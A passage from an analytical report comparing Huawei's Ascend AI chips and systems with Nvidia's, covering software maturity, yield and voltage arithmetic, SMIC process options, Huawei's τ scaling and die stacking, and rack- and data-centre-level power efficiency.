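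Some of the causes are very small. AMD's software lacked a function for copying many blocks of memory at once, which a specification sheet would not show. This made moving KV caches between the GPU and the server's main memory too slow to be useful, as SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M3 on AgentX* explains.

### CUDA and CANN

Nvidia's software platform, CUDA, had a twelve-year head start on Huawei's equivalent, CANN, and far more users to find its bugs. In 2025, Blablová and Rahman reported that developers often called CANN unstable and poorly documented, and that Huawei was sending engineers to customers such as Baidu and Tencent to help move their code to CANN.

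CANN has improved since. Huawei began opening CANN's source code in August 2025. Epoch AI notes that the Ascend 950 also uses some of its silicon to support the programming model that CUDA uses, and that earlier Ascends lacked this support. Only CUDA could run DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models properly on the day they were released. Both CUDA and CANN could run V4 properly on its release day, but AMD's software couldn't.

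That result makes Huawei look somewhat better than it should. DeepSeek gave Chinese companies such as Huawei early access to V4 but did not share it with US chipmakers for tuning, according to AI Proem's *Part 2*. Nvidia's chips still ran the model on the first day. Getting a model to run is also easier than reaching high utilisation, and Huawei reported the first speeds for the Ascend.

### DeepSeek on Ascend

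Training is harder than serving because thousands of chips must exchange updates at every step, and one failure can stop them all. DeepSeek reportedly tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia, according to Epoch AI.

The evidence since then is much better for serving than for training. Huawei said its chips did part of the training of V4 Flash but did not say which part, and DeepSeek has not said what it trained V4 on. In June 2026 the Shenzhen government announced that a Huawei-led team had post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model on 1,000 Ascend 910C chips (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). Much of post-training, which refines an existing model, consists of generating and scoring answers, so it is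 closer to serving than to pre-training, the long first run that creates the model.

The strongest evidence that Chinese chips can handle pre-training comes from Meituan, a delivery company. It said it trained LongCat 2.0 on more than 50,000 domestic accelerators without having to return to an earlier checkpoint. Cunningham, in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, finds this technically feasible. The chips had less than 80 GB of memory each, which suggests they were Huawei's older 910B or something similar. Nobody outside Meituan has confirmed the account, and Meituan has not disclosed its chip utilisation.

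By December 2026 DeepSeek was serving V4.1 Flash to customers on the Ascend 950, and it published the inference code. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that, in a two-hour sample, the median wait for the first token was 277 milliseconds and each stream then ran at about 138 tokens a second. Those speeds are good for users, but utilisation cannot be calculated from them, because DeepSeek did not say how many chips it used and most of the input came from cache.

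DeepSeek's next model will be a more direct test. The company plans to train V5 mainly on the Ascend 950 in 2027, according to Li (2026, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*).

### Will forced use mature CANN?

Epoch AI describes how CANN could catch up. Nvidia's software improved because leading AI companies used its chips intensively and exposed the bottlenecks. Export controls now push Chinese companies onto Ascend, and a shortage of chips gives them a strong reason to tune their code. They could give Huawei the same kind of feedback and may share more about their models than Western companies would.

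This has already started. In September 2026 DeepSeek released Ascend versions of its kernels and of TileLang, the language it uses to write them. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) calls Huawei's ecosystem "already mature", while Epoch AI puts CANN years behind CUDA. Both could be right about different users. DeepSeek has excellent kernel engineers and needs Ascend to run only its own models, whereas a smaller company has to rely on whatever Huawei and others have already written. Chinese labs also still choose Nvidia's chips when they can get them, which weakens the feedback.

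Even if CANN matched CUDA, Huawei would close only part of the gap with Nvidia. Cunningham estimates that Nvidia's GB300 has about five times the raw arithmetic speed of an Ascend 950DT in the same formats, but delivers eight to ten times as much in large training runs. Nvidia's utilisation, counting time lost to failures, would then be 1.6 to 2 times Huawei's. Equal utilisation would reduce the training gap to about five times, and better software could reduce it further only if Huawei's utilisation passed Nvidia's. These are estimates from a model, since nobody has published a training run on both chips.

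### Better software and better models

A faster kernel for Ascend helps only Ascend, so it changes the performance ratio between Huawei's chips and Nvidia's. A model that needs half the arithmetic and half the memory traffic for each token runs twice as fast on both, so the ratio stays the same. DeepSeek V4's compressed attention, for instance, makes the KV cache about 50 times smaller at a context of a million tokens on either company's chips, so it would be a mistake to credit that gain to Huawei's software.

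The speed ratio between two chips does change if a model reduces arithmetic and memory traffic by different amounts. The B300 has twice the memory bandwidth of the Ascend 950DT and 6.75 times the FP4 speed. A program that does 400 operations per byte is limited by memory on both chips, so the B300 is twice as fast. If a new model design reads fewer bytes and does 1,000 operations for each, the Ascend is limited by its 2 PFLOPS of arithmetic. The B300 can read enough data for 8 PFLOPS, so it is four times as fast. A memory-saving idea from a Chinese lab can therefore help Nvidia's chips more than Huawei's.

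Meituan designed LongCat to do the opposite. It stores common token patterns in a block of 135 billion parameters, which replaces some arithmetic with memory reads and so suits chips that are slow at arithmetic.

### Mistaking the age of the software for the node

New chips usually run immature software, while older chips run mature software or get no attention from developers. According to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX*, Nvidia's Hopper chips run Kimi K3 badly because nobody has written the kernels the model needs. Comparing Hopper with Blackwell on that model therefore exaggerates the hardware gain. The process contributes nothing to that exaggeration, since both generations use the same 5 nm family.

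The opposite error, underestimating new hardware, is just as easy to make. In May 2025, a comparison would have shown the GB200 rack offering no more performance per dollar than the H100. Two months later, it offered 1.5 times as much. Repeating the test a few months later helps, because the chips will not have changed, so any change in the gap between them must come from software.

### Using peak figures as forecasts

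A cluster's real output can be far below its peak, as in the training of LongCat. Cunningham estimates that the training took about 10²⁵ operations. Blablová and Rahman list the 910B at 376 TFLOPS in FP16, so 50,000 of them have a combined peak of 18.8 million TFLOPS and would finish in about six days at that rate. Huawei has reported 30% utilisation in a well-tuned training run on about 6,000 Ascends. If the cluster also makes progress only 60% of the time because of failures and restarts, it delivers 0.30 × 0.60 = 18% of its peak, and training takes 34 days. Cunningham's estimate is about 33 days.

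Peak performance figures are not always comparable, even between chips from one maker. Huawei's 910B has a higher official peak than the original 910, but about a quarter of the increase seems to come from a change in how Huawei calculates the peak, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

Mixing peak and achieved speeds causes a subtler error. DeepSeek's tests put the 910C at about 60% of the H100's performance. Blablová and Rahman take 60% of the H100's peak, which gives 593 TFLOPS, or about 80% of the 910C's peak of 752. But the H100 achieves 700 to 750 TFLOPS in practice, and 60% of that is 420 to 450, or 56–60% of the 910C's peak. Huawei's chip therefore appears to achieve a larger share of its peak than Nvidia's in the first calculation but a smaller share in the second.

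## What a designer on an older process can do instead

A designer who can't buy a newer process can still narrow the gap by using more silicon, lowering the supply voltage, specializing the chip for fewer tasks, or stacking one layer of logic on another. The foundry can also try to draw finer lines with its old machines. Each method has a drawback, usually more silicon or lower yield. Competitors on newer processes can use nearly all of these methods too, so the designer needs ones that help an older process more than a newer one.

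### More silicon

The most direct substitute for denser transistors is more area, but a larger die is more likely to contain a manufacturing defect. If defects land at random, with an average of D per square centimetre, the share of dies of area A that have none is

Y = exp(−D × A)

Foundries rarely publish defect density (D), so this example assumes 0.3 defects per cm². At that density, about 30% of 400 mm² dies work, compared with about 14% of 665 mm² dies. Ignoring waste at the edge, a 300 mm wafer holds about 177 of the smaller dies, of which 53 work, giving about 21,000 mm² of good silicon. It holds 106 of the larger dies, of which about 14 work, giving less than 10,000 mm².

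Huawei moved from the larger of these two sizes to the smaller. The Ascend 910C has two compute dies of about 665 mm² each, many of them made by TSMC. The Ascend 950 relies much more on SMIC and has two compute dies of about 400 mm² each. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably shrank the dies to improve yield. The formula underestimates how many accelerator dies are usable, because a designer can switch off a faulty core and sell the rest of the die, but defects still reduce yield more for large dies.

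Designers can test small dies, discard the bad ones and join the good ones in a package. At 0.3 defects per cm², two good 400 mm² dies take about 2,700 mm² of wafer, while one good 800 mm² die would take about 8,800 mm². Assembly then becomes the risk, because a failure can waste good dies and scarce memory. If each part attaches successfully 99% of the time, a package with 10 parts succeeds 90% of the time and one with 30 parts only 74%.

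Huawei's roadmap depends on packages like these. It calls for performance to double from the Ascend 950 to the 960, and again to the 970 in late 2028, a fourfold increase. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to add only about 20% to density, so larger dies, more dies and better design would have to supply the remaining factor of about 3.3.

A larger die is also harder to supply with data. In a conventional package, memory traffic, links and power enter through the die's perimeter. Doubling a die's width and height gives it four times the area for arithmetic but only twice the perimeter. Tingbo He, who heads Huawei's semiconductor business and is the main source for its stacking plans, calls this the fan-out dilemma in *A Time Scaling Theory for Multi-Layer Electronic Systems* (2026).

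The leader can add silicon too, and more cheaply, because more of its dies work. At an assumed 0.1 defects per cm², 45% of 800 mm² dies are good, compared with 9% at 0.3. TSMC's planned growth in package size, to 14 reticles by 2028, will also let Nvidia use more silicon. Extra area makes Huawei's chips faster, but on present plans it doesn't narrow their performance gap with Nvidia's.

### Silicon traded for voltage

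A designer can use twice the silicon to save energy by running twice as many arithmetic units at half the clock rate. Throughput stays the same, and the slower clock allows a lower supply voltage. Lowering it from 0.9 to 0.7 V reduces the switching energy per operation to (0.7/0.9)² = 0.60 of its original value. TSMC claims 0.64 to 0.70 for each recent full node, so doubling the silicon saves about as much energy per operation as moving forward one node.

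The voltage cut is realistic. A straight line between the slowest and fastest operating points of Nvidia's 5 nm test chip gives about 1,350 MHz at 0.9 V and half that speed at 0.65 V.

Leakage offsets some of the gain, because twice as many transistors leak. Suppose switching uses 90 W of a 100 W chip and leakage uses the other 10 W. With twice the units at 0.7 V, switching falls to 54 W. If each transistor still leaks the same current, leakage rises to 10 × 2 × 0.78 = 16 W. The total is 70 W, the same 30% reduction that TSMC promised for the move from N7 to N5.

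Lowering the voltage further brings much less benefit. At 0.5 V, about the practical minimum, the test chip's voltage-frequency line gives only 260 MHz, so the designer needs 5.2 times the original silicon. Switching power falls to 28 W, but leakage rises to 29 W, for a total of 57 W.

In Huawei's published measurements, the neural processing unit (NPU) in its newest phone processor, the Kirin 9050 Pro, does the same 29 TOPS as its predecessor at a 63% lower clock rate. The voltage fell from 0.85 to 0.55 V and power by 66%, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Addresses Tau Scaling Heat Concerns* (2026). At the lower clock rate, the NPU has to do 2.7 times as much work per cycle. Huawei replaced one large core and two small ones with four large ones, according to 上海证券报's *华为何庭波再发韬定律论文，大咖系统解读* (2026).

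The lower voltage alone would cut the NPU's energy to (0.55/0.85)² = 0.42 of its old value, and Huawei measured 0.34. Shorter wires and other design changes account for the remaining factor of 0.81.

Nvidia can make the same trade, and it has more transistors per square millimetre to work with. But Huawei may give up less by making it while the supply of HBM limits how many accelerators it can finish, because extra logic wafers have few better uses. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to ease by 2028, and a chip with much more logic could make SMIC's wafer output the limit instead.

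### A chip for each job

Low-precision number formats need little silicon, but they no longer distinguish Huawei from Nvidia, because the Ascend 950 and Nvidia's chips both compute in FP8 and FP4. Splitting inference between different chips still offers some benefit. Huawei's 950PR, for prefill, has 128 GB of cheap memory at 1.6 TB/s, and its 950DT, for decode, has up to 144 GB at 4 TB/s.

Prefill can use slow memory because it does many operations on each byte it reads. In FP8 the 950PR does 1 PFLOPS, or 625 operations for each byte its memory can deliver. Reading a 2,048-token prompt with Llama 3.1 8B in FP8 takes about 4,100 operations per byte, so the arithmetic units limit the speed and faster memory would add almost nothing. Decode takes far fewer operations per byte and would leave most of the 950PR's arithmetic units idle.

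Huawei saves scarce HBM by giving its Ascend 950PR a different memory, probably closer to the LPDDR used in phones. Epoch AI estimates that 950PRs will be half of the 1.5 million Ascends Huawei makes in 2026. With this split, an operator has to guess the right mix of 950PRs and chips with HBM, and move each user's KV cache from one to the other.

Designers on newer processes can also use separate chips for prompts and answers, so the method doesn't specifically offset an older process. Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 has the same 2 PFLOPS in FP4 and 1.6 TB/s of memory bandwidth as the 950PR, and CoreWeave's test of Rubin also split the work this way.

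### Finer lines without EUV: N+4 and N+5

SMIC can still shrink its cells with DUV machines. The possible N+4 process, at 137.8 MTr/mm², would need several changes at once, and STEEL Team and colleagues describe what each would cost:

| Change from N+3 to N+4 | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Four metal 0 tracks per cell in place of five | about 15% shorter cells | fewer wires inside each cell |
| Half the gap between the two transistor types | makes room for the shorter cell | less layout freedom |
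| Metal 2 spacing from 40 to about 35 nm | keeps enough wires between cells | a second halving of the spacing |
| Gate pitch from 57 to 54 nm | narrower cells | metal 1 at 36 nm, with a second halving, or far fewer metal 1 wires |

Intel reached a similar gate pitch without EUV, and Intel and TSMC have both closed the gap between transistor types, so each change is plausible by itself, but together they leave SMIC little margin for error.

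By the yield formula, a small rise in defects could cancel the density gain. N+4 would hold 1.215 times as many transistors per square millimetre as N+3. If the extra steps raised defects from 0.3 to 0.35 per cm² and Huawei kept its dies at 400 mm², yield would fall from 30% to 25%, and each wafer would carry 1.215 × 0.82 = 0.995 times as many working transistors as before. Huawei would do better to keep the same transistor count and shrink the die to 329 mm², which would give about 1.27 times as many good chips per wafer.

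N+5, at 163.6 MTr/mm², would move the power wiring and some transistor contacts to the back of the wafer. SMIC could then widen its tightest wire pitch slightly, to about 34 nm, but it would have to thin the wafer, align patterns on both sides and expose the contacts from behind, none of which it does in production today. STEEL Team and colleagues think N+5 would match the density of the faster cells in Intel's 18A at a much higher cost. There is also little room left to shrink the gate pitch, since 48 nm has been the practical limit even with EUV.

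TSMC doesn't need to copy this route. Epoch AI expects TSMC's best process to stay about twice as dense as SMIC's through 2030.

### τ scaling and LogicFolding

Huawei announced its alternative in May 2026. Tingbo He proposed that the industry measure progress by time instead of transistor size. In this proposal, τ (tau) is a delay, such as the time a transistor takes to switch, a signal takes to cross a circuit, or a message takes to pass between two servers. Each generation should divide τ by a factor α, which the paper puts at about 1.3 a year for phones and up to 10 a year for AI systems.

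Those rates are ambitions. According to ZeR0's *华为何庭波，发表“韬定律”V2论文* (2026), the May version presented them as production experience, and the July revision changed them to expectations for the next ten years. STEEL Team and colleagues note that the rest of the industry already calls this approach system-technology co-optimisation. Dennard's rules told designers how a given shrink would change power and speed, whereas τ scaling gives engineers a common unit but doesn't predict how far any delay can fall.

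LogicFolding splits a block of logic between two dies and bonds them face to face, so a signal can cross to the other layer instead of travelling across the die. Wires cause much of the delay on a chip's critical path, the slowest route that signals take from one set of storage circuits to the next, and this delay limits the clock rate. Designers speed up long wires with amplifying circuits called buffers, but these take space and power.

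Folding a square block into two layers of half the area makes each side 1/√2 = 0.71 times as long, which shortens a wire across the block by about 29%. Huawei reported similar reductions, about 30% on one core in May and 20% on typical cores in September, with cuts of up to 70% on some critical paths. Shorter wires help the clock signal in particular, because its wires switch on every cycle. One block needed 19,000 clock buffers instead of 43,600, according to 快科技's *3D堆叠不会烧！华为韬定律用实测数据反驳3D堆叠发热论* (2026).

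The connections between layers have to be very dense for this to work. Huawei uses hybrid bonding, which joins copper pads on the two dies without solder. Its pads are 1.5 µm apart, and the top wires on each die are 0.72 µm apart, a ratio of about 2. Tingbo He puts the useful limit at roughly 3, above which designers can only move whole blocks between layers. Near 1, they can place individual cells on either layer almost as if the bond were one more layer of wiring. The Kirin 9050 Pro has about 50 million of these connections, but only 10–15% carry signals. Most of the others balance the power supply. Huawei plans to reduce the pad spacing to 0.72 µm, with more than 200 million connections, within three years.

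Huawei also expects faster clocks. The main core of its phone processors went from 2.6 GHz in 2023 to 2.75 GHz in 2025, and the folded chip reaches 3.1 GHz. The targets are 3.39 GHz in 2027, 3.71 GHz in 2028, 4.0 GHz in 2029 and about 5 GHz by 2031. So far, it has working silicon only for the first two folded generations.

### What Huawei measured

The July revision compared the folded chip with the flat Kirin 9030 Pro at equal performance and 25 °C, and a September paper extended the comparison to other parts of the chip. All the figures come from Huawei.

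| Part of the chip | Supply voltage | Power | Power per mm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main CPU core | 1.1 to 0.9 V | −41% | −5.6% |
| NPU | 0.85 to 0.55 V | −66% | −73% |
| Graphics | about 0.2 V lower | −58% | not reported |
| Signal processor | not reported | −25% | +24% |

The CPU row comes from Tingbo He's July revision and the others from the September paper. The May version said the CPU core was 41% more efficient, but the July revision says it uses 41% less power. At the same performance, a chip that is 41% more efficient uses 29% less power, while one that uses 41% less power does 1.69 times as much work per joule.

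The lower voltage explains most of the CPU's saving too. Dropping from 1.1 V to 0.9 V would by itself cut power to (0.9/1.1)², or 0.67, of its original level, and the measured figure is 0.59. Folding helps by making the circuit fast enough to run at the lower voltage. The CPU gained least of the three main parts because much of its work is sequential and can't be spread across extra cores. Neural networks split easily, so accelerators may gain more.

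A phone core at 1.1 V has much more room to lower its voltage than an accelerator at 0.75 V. Based on the line relating voltage to clock rate for Nvidia's test chip, lowering the accelerator's voltage by 0.2 V would cut its clock rate by more than half. A folded accelerator would therefore probably save less power than the Kirin did, unless Huawei also gave it far more arithmetic units.

### The chip on sale

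Huawei launched the Kirin 9050 Pro in a folding phone on 7 September 2026. According to Chu (2026), *Chinese tech giant Huawei unveils Mate 90 series smartphones*, only the Pro Max has this chip in the Mate 90 range, unveiled on 1 October, and the two cheaper models use the Kirin 9030 and 9035.

The headline gain at the launch was 42%, but reports disagree about the baseline. Global Times' *Huawei unveils high-performance chip for first time in 6 years* (2026) gives it as the gain over the Kirin 9030 Pro, while TrendForce's *Huawei, Xiaomi Unveil New Foldables on Same Day* (2026) gives it as the gain of the whole phone over one with the older Kirin 9020. The older baseline is more likely, because Huawei later claimed smaller gains over a Kirin 9030 Pro phone, 25% for the CPU and 40% for graphics, as 雷峰网's *首款韬定律逻辑折叠芯片量产，麒麟9050让华为旗舰手机玩出什么新花样？* reports.

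A laboratory working for the video channel Geekerwan has since cut the chip open. Bùi's *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* describes an upper die made on SMIC's N+3 process and a lower die made on the older N+2, though neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed this. In the main core, most of the arithmetic units are on the upper die, and the caches are directly beneath them on the lower die. About 80,000 vertical connections carry power and signals up through the lower die, and the clearance around them takes up about 8% of that die's usable area.

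### Objections to the density figures

Huawei says that folding raised density from 155 to 238 MTr/mm² and will raise it to about 400 in 2031, as dense as a 1.4 nm process. These numbers are inflated, partly because Huawei calculates density as 2 ÷ (gate pitch × cell height), while the Bohr metric uses about 1.474 instead of 2. For N+3, Huawei's formula gives 154 MTr/mm² instead of 113. In Caixin's *Huawei’s Bid to Rewrite the Rules of Chip Scaling* (2026), the consultant Wu Zihao calculates that the formula overstates density by 35.7%.

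The second is that Huawei counts density per footprint instead of per layer. The table removes only the first effect.

| Chip or target | Huawei's formula | Bohr metric |
|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9030 Pro, one layer, 2025 | 155 | 114 |
| Kirin 9050 Pro, two layers, 2026 | 238 | 175 |
| Huawei's target for 2030 | 292 | 215 |
| Huawei's target for 2031 | 400 | 295 |
| AMD MI450X, two layers, 2026 | 624 | 460 |

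The right-hand column reconciles Epoch AI's figures of 292 and 400 with SemiAnalysis's 215 and 295 for the same roadmap. By the same count, SemiAnalysis's figure for AMD's stack is already 1.56 times Huawei's target for 2031.

If the Kirin's two dies are the same size, its 175 MTr/mm² works out to only about 88 MTr per square millimetre of silicon that SMIC processes, compared with 113 for plain N+3. The older process on the lower die and the space around the vertical connections probably explain much of the shortfall. Folding saves space, wire and energy, but it doesn't give Huawei more transistors per wafer.

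The jump from 292 to 400 also needs something new, because by Huawei's formula two full layers of N+3 hold at most about 310. STEEL Team and colleagues suggest a third layer, some use of EUV, or much denser DUV printing.

### Heat and yield in a stack

Heat from the layer farther from the cooler has to cross the other layer to escape. Tingbo He argues that a stack makes less heat because much of a chip's energy goes into moving data, and folding shortens the distance the data travels. Huawei also left the circuits that use the most power unfolded and put the hottest blocks where heat escapes most easily.

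Huawei's table shows the limits of that answer. The signal processor used 25% less power in 40% less area, so its heat per square millimetre rose, though Huawei says the 2027 chip fixes this. The CPU core's power density hardly changed. Tingbo He also concedes that τ scaling is a law about time, and that a designer who uses all the saved time for a faster clock may increase power use.

Stacked compute layers are harder to cool in an accelerator than in a phone, because an H100 draws 700 W and a phone chip perhaps 10 W. Suppose two identical layers are stacked and the cooler can remove only as much heat as one layer produced at full speed. If power rises with clock speed to an exponent of 2.2 to 2.7, as TSMC's claims imply, each layer has to slow to about three-quarters of its original clock speed. The stack then does about 1.5 times the work of one full-speed layer, using twice the silicon.

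Yield depends on whether the designer uses the second layer to shrink the chip's footprint or to add silicon. Huawei bonds whole wafers together, so it can't discard bad dies first, and a stack works only if both layers do. At defect density D, folding a design of area A into two layers of A/2 gives exp(−D × A/2)² = exp(−D × A), the same yield as the flat chip before any bonding losses. This fits Tingbo He's remark, reported by Caixin, that the folded Kirin yields slightly better than its predecessor. Doubling the silicon in the same footprint squares the yield. Epoch AI's example starts from a 137 mm² phone die that yields 70%. A stack of two would yield about 50%. At the same defect density, an 800 mm² die would yield 12% and a stack of two only 1 to 2%.

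Testing dies before bonding them would avoid most of that loss, but sources disagree on whether China can buy the machines this requires. TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper* quotes a Taiwanese professor, B.W. Yang, who says the machines are under strict export controls and that Huawei chose whole-wafer bonding for this reason. Epoch AI lists them as uncontrolled and finds that the controls fall mainly on tools for etching and filling the vertical connections, which matter most for improving yield and adding a third layer.

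### The leader stacks too

Jensen Huang called Huawei's approach solid but no threat to TSMC, which has worked on stacking for about a decade. AMD already places compute dies on top of dies that hold cache and communication circuits. Huawei divides the chip more finely, splitting a single block of logic between layers, and this may be the only technique here in which Huawei is ahead. But the technique doesn't depend on an old process, so TSMC's customers could adopt it.

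Nvidia reportedly plans to stack dies in Feynman, its 2028 generation on A16. Epoch AI estimates that Feynman would have more than 500 MTr/mm² per footprint if both layers use A16. Huawei's Ascend 970, due the same year, will probably have one layer of N+4 at about 137 MTr/mm², so Nvidia's advantage in density per footprint would grow from 2 times to nearly 4.

Huawei plans its first folded accelerator, the Ascend 990, for around 2030. If it reached 215 MTr/mm², the transistor density that Huawei's phone roadmap implies for that year, Feynman, by then two years old, would still be about 2.3 times as dense.

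## Carrying the gap through to racks, data centres and electricity bills

Servers, racks and data centres each add equipment that draws power, so the efficiency gap between two chips can change at each level. The value of the final gap depends on whether the operator is short of electricity, chips or money.

### CloudMatrix 384 against the GB200 NVL72

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, introduced in 2025, connects 384 Ascend 910C accelerators into one scale-up system. Nvidia's closest equivalent, the GB200 NVL72, connects 72 Blackwell GPUs. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), published by SemiAnalysis, compares the two. The speeds and the CloudMatrix power figure in the table come from heise online's *Huawei competes against Nvidia with many chips*.

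| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| Racks | 16 | 1 | 16 |
| Peak FP16 speed | 300 PFLOPS | 180 PFLOPS | 1.7 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,230 TB/s | 576 TB/s | 2.1 |
| Power | about 560 kW | about 137 kW | 4.1 |
| FP16 speed per watt | 0.54 TFLOPS | 1.31 TFLOPS | 1/2.5 |

The 137 kW figure for the NVL72 is Huawei's 560 kW divided by SemiAnalysis's ratio of 4.1. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* puts the efficiency gap at 2.3 times instead of 2.5, which would mean the NVL72 draws about 146 kW. For work limited by memory bandwidth, such as decode, SemiAnalysis puts the gap in power per unit of bandwidth at only 1.9 times.

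The gap is smaller between the bare chips. The speeds above work out to 0.78 PFLOPS for each Ascend and 2.5 for each Blackwell GPU. Blablová and Rahman list the 910C at 700 W, and the GPUs in the NVL72 are rated at 1,200 W. The Ascend therefore delivers 1.12 TFLOPS per watt and the Blackwell 2.08, or 1.9 times as much. TSMC's claims imply that N4P is 1.74 to 1.83 times as efficient as N7, so the process alone could account for most of the gap.

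The rest of the gap comes from the equipment around the chips. The CloudMatrix draws 1.46 kW per accelerator, 2.1 times the chip's rated power, while the NVL72 draws 1.9 kW, or 1.6 times. The gap therefore grows by a factor of 1.3 (2.1 ÷ 1.6) between chip and system.

Number formats can widen the gap further. The 910C supports FP16 and 8-bit integers but not FP4. The CloudMatrix reaches about 580 PFLOPS in 8-bit work, while Nvidia's NVL72 reaches 720 in dense FP4. For a model that tolerates FP4, the NVL72 does about five times as many operations per joule. The newer Ascend 950 supports FP4, which removes this part of the disadvantage.

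### Why more chips need more links

A designer who uses five weak chips in place of one strong one has to connect five times as many. Each chip also holds a smaller part of the model, so more of the data it needs is on other chips.

*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes a system of 48 servers, each with eight accelerators and seven switch chips. Those chips connect to another 112 in four separate racks. The system has 448 switch chips in total, more than one per accelerator, whereas Nvidia's NVL72 has 18 for its 72 GPUs, according to Patel and Nishball's *Nvidia's Optical Boogeyman* (2024).

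Huawei needs the second layer because a switch chip has a limited number of ports. Each chip in the second layer has 48, one for each server, so the design can hold at most 384 accelerators. A message between servers passes through three switches, compared with one in the NVL72. Huawei reports that bandwidth between servers is still less than 3% below bandwidth within a server, and that the extra delay is under a microsecond. The main drawback of the larger system is the extra equipment and power it needs.

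Links between racks add to the system's power use. At these speeds copper cables work over only a couple of metres, which is enough inside a rack but not across 16 racks. Longer links use optical fibre, with a transceiver at each end to convert electrical signals to light or back. SemiAnalysis counts 6,912 transceivers in the CloudMatrix, or 18 per accelerator. If each drew 6 W, which is an assumption, they would use 41 kW, or 7% of the system's power. The accelerators use about 269 kW. That leaves about 250 kW for the 192 processors, the switches, the fans and conversion losses, so the optics are probably not the main reason for the overhead.

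SemiAnalysis says the system's network uses no copper links, while Epoch AI describes copper links within each rack and optical links between racks.

In 2022 Nvidia announced a similar system, Ranger, that would have joined 256 H100s through two layers of switches. It dropped the design because, according to SemiAnalysis, the transceivers and the extra switch layer made it too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable to produce. Nvidia could do without it because its GPUs are powerful enough that most of the heavy communication can stay within a small group.

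### The 8,192-chip Atlas 950

Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, connects up to 8,192 Ascend 950 chips and was due in the fourth quarter of 2026. According to *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperCluster* (Tom's Hardware, 2025), 64 of these systems together reach 524 EFLOPS in FP8 (one EFLOPS is 1,000 PFLOPS). One SuperPoD therefore peaks at 8.2 EFLOPS, about as much as 23 NVL72 racks.

At this size Huawei can no longer let every chip communicate with every other at full speed. Epoch AI describes a hierarchy of 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod of 1,024, and eight pods in the whole system. A Blackwell GPU can send 0.9 TB/s to any other GPU in its rack. Each Huawei chip can send slightly more, 1 TB/s, into the network, but data for a distant chip then crosses links that many other chips share.

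Suppose each of 8,192 chips sends the same amount of data to every other chip. Of each chip's 8,191 destinations, 63 are in the same rack, 960 are elsewhere in the same pod and 7,168 are in other pods. So 87.5% of the traffic crosses the top layer of the network, and less than 1% stays in the rack. Software has to place the work so that most communication stays local, or the extra chips will spend much of their time waiting.

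Mixture-of-experts models suit the design better than most. Huawei says that 96% of the messages chips exchange when running these models are two bytes long. With messages this small, the number a chip can send each second matters more than the bandwidth of its links. Huawei has not published the bandwidth available between distant chips, so outsiders cannot calculate how much of the 8.2 EFLOPS a real program would get.

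### From the system to the whole site

Epoch AI estimates three overheads for a data centre full of GB200 racks running at its peak. The servers draw 1.53 times the power of their GPUs. Other computing equipment, such as the switches between servers, multiplies that by 1.14. Cooling, lighting and conversion losses multiply the total by 1.4. Together they multiply GPU power by 2.44, so a GPU rated at 1.2 kW needs 2.9 kW from the grid, and GPUs use 41% of the site's power.

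The last two factors apply to Huawei's systems as well. If they are the same for both companies, the gap is still 2.5 for the whole site. Cooling could change it, since Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes a factor of 1.2 for companies such as Google and 1.4 for most others. If a Chinese site had a factor of 1.2 and an American one 1.4, the gap would fall to 2.1.

Applying an overhead twice is a common error, and it is easy to miss because the result still looks plausible. The CloudMatrix's 560 kW already includes its servers and scale-up network, so multiplying it by 1.53 would make Huawei's system look only 65% as efficient as it is.

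### Horinger and Colossus 2

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows the gap at the scale of a whole site. Cottier and Bye (2026, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*) used satellite images to estimate each building's power for Epoch AI, based on the number, type and size of its cooling units. They also looked for signs that the buildings were running, such as vapour above the cooling towers and blurred fans. They excluded one zone because it had too few cooling towers for powerful AI chips.

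Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the power in use at 170 MW. The four buildings have enough cooling for 286 MW of computing equipment, but Epoch AI assumes that about 76% of the racks are in use, and the fourth building was not expected to open until December 2026.

Cottier and Bye estimate that this supports 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. Those chips equal 81,000 H100s in 8-bit arithmetic, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times as much compute as Horinger.

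| | Horinger | Colossus 2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power of computing equipment | 170 MW | 946 MW | 5.6 |
| Compute, in H100-equivalents | 81,000 | 1,112,000 | 13.7 |
| H100-equivalents per MW | 476 | 1,175 | 2.5 |

The figures for Colossus 2 come from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026). Horinger's site is 5.6 times smaller and its chips are 2.5 times less efficient, and these two factors multiply. With chips as efficient as Nvidia's, it would have about 200,000 H100-equivalents, only 18% of Colossus 2's total. Most of the gap therefore comes from the size of the site and the number of chips in it.

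The 2.5 figure agrees with the CloudMatrix comparison but isn't independent evidence. Epoch AI calculates the number of chips by dividing a site's power by the power each chip needs, so the efficiency gap is partly an assumption. The power estimate is also uncertain, and Epoch AI expects 80% of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

Matching Colossus 2 with 910Cs would take about 2.3 GW and 1.46 million chips. China could probably supply the electricity, but Huawei had sold only about 907,000 910Cs by the end of March 2026.

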